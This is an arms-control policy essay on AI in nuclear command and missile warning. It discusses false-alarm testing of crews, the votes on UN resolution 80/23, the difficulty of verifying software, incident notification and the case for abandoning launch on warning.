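Before a warning centre adopts an AI program, somebody should test whether its officers can still reject a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systematically. Part of such an assessment could take fairly little work, because one exercise with simulated attacks and false alarms would both measure automation bias and give direct estimates of a and b.

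The number of trials is manageable. If crews wrongly approved 5 per cent of false alarms, the chance that they would reject 59 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. So 59 correct rejections in a row would be good evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. Equally strong evidence that it is below 1 per cent would take 299. Crews must not be able to tell from quirks of the exercise which alarms are false, and evaluators would have to repeat the test after every major change to the software.

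Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Officers who know they are in an exercise may also be more willing to say no than they would be in a real crisis. He therefore favours the precautionary principle, under which anyone who wants to introduce a technology must show that it is safe.

This work fits naturally into fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that error, intrusion or manipulation could trigger them. The reviews requested in Rome would miss the program at minute 14, because it was authorised and nobody had tampered with it. A better review would start with a wrong answer from an approved program and trace it up the chain of command, recording at each step who could have noticed the error, what they would have needed to see and whether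 they had the authority to stop it.

A state reviewing itself has an incentive to be lenient. Writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, Kimball called for independent audits as well as regular reports by military officials. A security-cleared auditor from outside the command could run the false-alarm test and give the results to a legislature in secret. Congress could require this of American forces without any agreement from Russia or China.

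## What can arms control do about it?

Arms control could probably strengthen governments' promises to keep humans in control of a launch, help rivals explain accidents to each other, and give leaders more time to decide. It is much less likely to keep AI out of missile warning, because outsiders can't easily check what software a state runs and no nuclear-armed state voted for the first UN resolution on the subject.

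### A resolution without nuclear-armed supporters

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted for it, nine voted against and 44 abstained. In the text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members did four things:

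- They demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3, including any parts that use AI.
- They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies promising that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
- They called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as advance notice of exercises, that reduce suspicion between rivals.
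- They put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

The resolution is not legally binding, and it does not call for removing AI from NC3. Its demand for human control applies to all nine nuclear-armed states, but its request for published policies may not cover four of them, because they are not "nuclear-weapon states" under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Even so, six nuclear-armed states voted against and three abstained. The reasons below come from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

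| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The Assembly should not discuss this before the nuclear-weapon states have done so |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in RSIS's account |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear-weapon states |
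| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond NC3 and differences in how states run NC3 and disclose information about it |
| India | Abstained | None in RSIS's account |

The Western objection has some basis. The preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it might prevent a false alarm. States without nuclear weapons made similar points, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but wanted the text to say more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought one paragraph confused general digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

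That objection could explain an abstention like Japan's, but it is a weak reason to vote no. The three Western governments had already promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which is arguably more than the Assembly demanded. RSIS suggests, probably correctly, that nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. They seem willing to promise human control but don't want other countries to decide the wording.

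The United States also objects to international rules on AI more broadly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the text could lead to "a global governance regime". The resolution still passed by 167 votes to five, and neither Britain nor France opposed it. Mexico's resolution therefore lost many votes because it dealt with nuclear weapons rather than military AI in general.

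Egypt's delegate was more pessimistic, regretting that the sponsors had given up a considerable part of their ambitions to reach agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still withheld their support. The concessions may have won over others, since Switzerland praised the sponsors for a more balanced text. But they won no votes from the governments whose systems were under discussion.

The First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, met again in October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes India's delegate there, Manish Tewari, as saying that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. India can hold that view and still dislike resolution 80/23, because the resolution covers the whole command system, including early warning,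 not only the final decision.

### Other meetings, and what is left of the old limits

In May 2026 the parties to the NPT ended a four-week review conference without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). The conference president drafted four versions of a final declaration but decided not to put the text to the members (L'Orient Today, *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*). The American and Russian reports to the conference each endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but only as national statements.

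States that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, did reach agreement in December 2026. According to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, the 75 parties warned that AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their statement covers early warning, which the Rome declaration's treaty clause omits. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

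Governments also discuss military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced the statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which, like resolution 80/23, is not binding. China attended but did not endorse the statement. This is less worrying given that Xi reached his understanding with Biden two months later.

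Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The two governments want different things from such talks. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council that month, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. They might still agree on a narrow matter, such as explaining an accident, because doing so would not require either to accept an international authority.

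New START expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the size of the American and Russian nuclear forces. The president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said this was the first time since 1972 that no such limits had existed (UA.News, *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*, 2026). According to a working paper for the NPT conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), nuclear-weapon states now have no legally binding, verifiable agreement of any kind on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

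The loss of New START makes an agreement on AI harder, even though it did not cover software, because the treaty gave American and Russian officials regular practice in exchanging data and settling complaints about compliance. Negotiators who can't agree on missile limits are also unlikely to start with software, because they can't count it.

### Counting missiles and checking software

Under New START, each side told the other how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, without needing to know how the warheads worked. Satellites helped between visits, because silos, submarines and bombers are large and take years to build.

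Suppose two states agree instead that no machine-learning software will assess missile warnings. An inspector visiting a warning centre would see racks of computers. The prohibited program might be on any of them, or on a computer elsewhere that sends its results to the centre. The staff could also delete the program before the visit and reinstall it afterwards from a disk, which is much easier to hide than a missile.

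Engineers can solve part of the problem with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file almost certainly gives a different hash. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and check months later that the file was the same, without reading its code. But a matching hash doesn't show that the approved program is safe, that the centre uses that file, or that no other software changes the data before it arrives.

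Inspectors would learn much more if they could examine and test the model itself. But someone who knows how the model distinguishes a missile from a cloud may be able to design a missile launch that looks like a cloud, or a signal that looks like an attack. So even a government that is honest about everything else has a good reason to hide its warning software.

Hiding a single piece of software can also have a larger effect than hiding a missile, because the software could affect every warning a country receives. One hidden missile changes little when each side has hundreds, so missile inspectors only had to catch violations large enough to matter.

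Lin concludes that states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear command, even with intrusive inspections. He is probably right about limits on warning and decision support software, because inspections thorough enough to show compliance would reveal more than governments would accept. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Indian research institute ORF, adds that rivals become more suspicious of each other when they can't easily verify how far the other has integrated AI. A state that can't tell may assume the worst and adopt AI itself.

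### What an unverified promise can do

Lin's argument is weaker against promises than against treaties with inspections. States have made useful nuclear arrangements that nobody could check. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming missiles at each other. Either side could have reversed this change to its computer settings within minutes. It did little to prevent a deliberate attack, but it may have reduced the harm from an accidental launch, and each country had its own reasons to want that.

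The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, shows the risk of a ban without verification. It banned a whole class of weapons in the 1970s without any inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. An unverified ban is much safer when countries would gain little by breaking it, but the Soviets had something to gain.

Promises to limit AI are more durable for some uses than for others. Most leaders do not want to give a machine authority to launch, so a promise not to do so largely confirms what they would do anyway. A promise to keep AI out of missile warning is more fragile, because a military might believe that the software would help it. In the earlier game of adopting AI or holding back, launch authority is the case with high expected harm from accidents, and missile warning is the case with low expected harm.

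Even a small chance of getting caught may deter a state that is tempted to adopt secretly. In that game, with an accident penalty of 0.5, a secret adopter gains half a point a year until its rival finds out and adopts too, and then loses 1.5 points a year.

Suppose the government counts next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, the following year's at 81 per cent, and so on. The later losses then add up to

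1.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …) = 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 points

If p is the chance of discovery in any year, a government gains from cheating only if 0.5 is greater than p × 13.5, which means p must be below 3.7 per cent. Deterring a less patient government requires a higher chance of discovery.

| Value of next year's points compared with this year's | Later loss if caught | Yearly chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
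|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5 | 3.7% |
| 80% | 6 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% |

The payoffs are invented, but they illustrate how deterrence can work even if inspectors miss some programs. A defector, a careless contractor, a leaked budget or a visible accident might give a rival a few per cent chance each year of discovering a program. That could be enough to deter a patient government, but it would not deter a leader who expected a war within months and cared little about later years.

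False accusations could be a bigger problem than undiscovered cheating. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concluded the other had cheated, the agreement would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, even if both sides kept it. An accused state could not easily clear itself, since it would have to prove that a program did not exist. The agreement should therefore give both sides a way to ask and answer questions before either retaliates.

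### Showing a practice instead of the code

States can also demonstrate how they use software without showing the software itself. For example, before the year 2000, engineers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would misread the date and produce false missile warnings. The United States invited Russian officers to Colorado, where they and American officers watched warning data together over the new year. Neither side inspected the other's code, but officers from both countries would have been there to discuss any false warning.

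This approach would suit some AI safeguards. A state could invite foreign officers to watch an exercise in which a crew received a false AI warning and rejected it because separate satellite and radar reports contradicted it. It could also show them that a launch required two people at separate consoles, and that no cable joined a warning computer to the equipment that transmits launch orders. Showing that there was no cable would partly demonstrate the physical separation that Kimball wants.

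The hosts could stage a demonstration and behave differently the next day, but even to stage it they would have to build the separate displays, write the procedure and train a crew to use it. A state that has done this is more likely to use the safeguard than one that has only promised to. The visitors could also learn what questions to ask when something looked wrong.

### Comparing the instruments

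Governments have at least five ways to limit AI in nuclear command. Nobody has tried most of them on AI, so the entries on membership and cheating are judgements.

| Instrument | What it would cover | Who would probably join | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ban | A named use, such as machine launch authority or AI in early warning | Several nuclear-armed states for launch authority; few for early warning | Spying, defectors or an accident; visits could check some physical barriers |
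| Treaty proposed in Rome | "Reckless integration" into command, control and launch systems | Mostly states without nuclear weapons | Unclear until members define "reckless" |
| Reciprocal declarations | Whatever each government agrees to describe | Any group of rivals willing to talk | A mismatch with budgets, contracts, exercises or intelligence |
| Incident notification | Faults, intrusions and false alarms as they happen | Most plausibly the United States, Russia and China | One side detects a change of alert that the other has not explained |
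| Unilateral rules | One state's own systems, in as much detail as it likes | That state alone | Auditors, legislators or whistleblowers |

**Functional ban.** A ban works best when the function is easy to name and few states want it. Giving machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons comes close to meeting both conditions. But negotiators would still have to decide whether Russia's Perimeter system complies if its crew is required to act on instrument readings. A good definition would require a person with the authority to refuse a launch, though inspectors could not verify that an officer really had that authority.

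Persuading states to ban AI in early warning would be much harder. In Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian writing on AI in nuclear command, reproduced by ORF, sources from all three countries present better warning as a goal. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of AI's risks and benefits in these systems as "heavily interconnected". A program that combines sensor data may reduce false alarms but also make the remaining ones more convincing, and a ban would remove both effects.

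The voting record suggests that many states would join the Rome treaty, but few, if any, of them would have nuclear weapons. Governments that would not support a non-binding demand for human control are unlikely to accept a binding prohibition with a vague central term.

Supporters can reply that a treaty may influence states outside it. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the ban treaty conference had affected the nuclear powers. She pointed to a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and wider compensation for victims of French tests. The timing alone doesn't show that the conference caused these benefits. They also concern past tests, and compensating victims is much easier for a government than changing how it commands its weapons.

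States could make reciprocal declarations about their use of AI, since outsiders now have to guess at a great deal. SIPRI (2026), comparing China, India and the United States, relied partly on technical journals, news and industry reports because official policy was unclear. Each declaration could briefly list the functions in which the state uses AI, the evidence officers receive that has not passed through the software, and the person with authority to switch the software off. None of this information would help an attacker fool a sensor.

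Declarations would also answer some of the objections to resolution 80/23. Pakistan complained that the text ignored differences between states, but in a declaration each government would describe its own arrangements. Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk first. They could do so as a group of five, or begin with the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen. If Russia refused there too, other states would have reason to doubt that it objected only to the forum.

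Governments might list only the uses of AI they are comfortable disclosing. A state could include predictive maintenance, for example, and leave out a program that recommends targets. An incomplete list is still a little more useful than none, because rivals can compare it with what they know.

**Incident notification.** The United States and Russia already have a suitable model in a 1971 agreement, which has no expiry date. Each must tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, whenever the event could create a risk of nuclear war. They could agree that this covers a false alarm produced by AI. They wouldn't have to define AI precisely, because the duty depends on the event, not the kind of software.

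A state that has raised its alert level by mistake usually wants its rival to know it was a mistake, so notification is one of the few measures where states mostly benefit from being honest. But there are serious exceptions. A government may hide a fault that shows its warning system is unreliable, and a government planning an attack could blame its preparations on a software error. The receiving state should therefore treat a message as one piece of evidence and check whether the forces return to normal.

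The US-China channel for AI incidents could do the same job if it connected people who knew about nuclear forces and had authority to speak. A message delayed for three hours in an office that handles commercial chatbots would be useless in a crisis.

**Unilateral rules** are the least impressive diplomatically, but a government can adopt them immediately. It can regulate software in much more detail than a treaty could, and its own auditors can see secrets that it would never show to foreigners. However, an American ban on AI launch decisions, for example, would not bind other countries, and a later Congress could repeal it.

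A unilateral step can also lead the other side to reciprocate. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps about a week later. No treaty or inspections backed these commitments, and Russia's later compliance was hard to confirm. But the two leaders acted far sooner than negotiators could have finished a treaty, during a political opportunity that did not last.

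For the next few years, unilateral rules combined with declarations and incident notification look more promising than a treaty. The exception is whether machines should have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The main nuclear-armed states' public statements on this are similar enough that a short joint pledge could be worth seeking at once.

### Planning without knowing what is inevitable

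*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, predicted that states would "inevitably" explore AI for nuclear weapon systems. States could explore AI without adopting it, but a planner who assumes they will adopt it may choose different measures from one who thinks governments can keep it out of these systems.

The table applies both assumptions to AI in missile warning and advice to leaders, where the outcome is most uncertain.

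| Measure | If AI will enter anyway | If governments can keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety methods and test standards with rivals | Useful, because a rival's false alarm could start a war | Risky, because it could make adoption easier and more respectable |
| Train crews now to work with AI | Useful | Mostly wasted, and creates pressure to use the software |
| Ban AI in early warning | Likely to fail, or to push it into secrecy | Useful |
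| Pause purchases while states negotiate | Delays learning and testing | Useful, because it keeps the choice open |
| Prohibit machine launch authority | Useful | Useful |
| Report false alarms and intrusions | Useful | Useful, because older software also fails |
| Leave launch on warning and allow more time | Useful | Useful |

Whether sharing a safety method reduces danger depends on whether the recipient would use AI anyway. Suppose American engineers find a way to stop warning software from reporting an unfamiliar object as a missile. If Russia is going to use such software anyway, giving Moscow the method makes Americans safer. But if Russian officers are holding back because they don't trust the software, the method might persuade them to adopt it. Sharing the method might therefore make each system less dangerous but increase the total danger by leading more states to use one.

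A government can make different assumptions about different uses of AI. AI-processed intelligence will almost certainly reach leaders, so it makes sense to plan for disclosure and checking. Governments can still avoid giving machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so a prohibition makes sense. A government could test missile-warning software without showing the results to officers on duty, which would let it learn without committing to use the software. It would have to keep the test from becoming a routine step towards adoption.

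Abandoning launch on warning is the most valuable measure that works under both assumptions. In the earlier example, two sensor channels sharing one AI model gave a false double alarm about once in 190 years. Over 50 years, a country with such a system would have about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false double alarm. If two rivals had similar but independent systems, the chance of at least one between them would be about 41 per cent. The error rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a country can't protect itself only by improving its own software.

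A country that waits out an attack before retaliating is protected from its own false alarms even if its rival keeps a policy of launching on warning, so adopting this policy also reduces the need for verification. The rival's mistakes could still destroy it, so both countries gain more if both change.

A promise to wait is as hard to check as a promise about software, because officers could secretly keep the old plans. States can make the promise more convincing by de-alerting, which means physically slowing a launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. India has promoted a UN resolution on de-alerting since 1998. But if two states both start putting warheads back on their missiles during a crisis, each may think the other is about to attack, and both will hurry. De-alerting is therefore much safer for forces that could survive an attack while they waited than for a few missiles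 at known bases.

India also told the First Committee that it was ready to turn its promise never to use nuclear weapons first into a legal agreement with other countries. Such an agreement could ease tensions, but it is no substitute for giving up launch on warning. A leader who launches because of a false alarm believes the other side has already attacked, and so may think the promise no longer applies.

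Other countries could make it easier for states with vulnerable missiles, such as China or Pakistan, to give up prompt launch by limiting missile defences or keeping attack submarines away from the waters where missile submarines patrol. Navies would resist the submarine restrictions because attack submarines also have conventional tasks.

The United States is better placed to take the first step because it has submarines at sea. It could remove the option to launch silo-based missiles on warning from its war plans, practise delayed retaliation, and make sure orders could reach the submarines even if Washington had been destroyed. It could start without knowing what software Russia was running or waiting for an agreed definition of AI.
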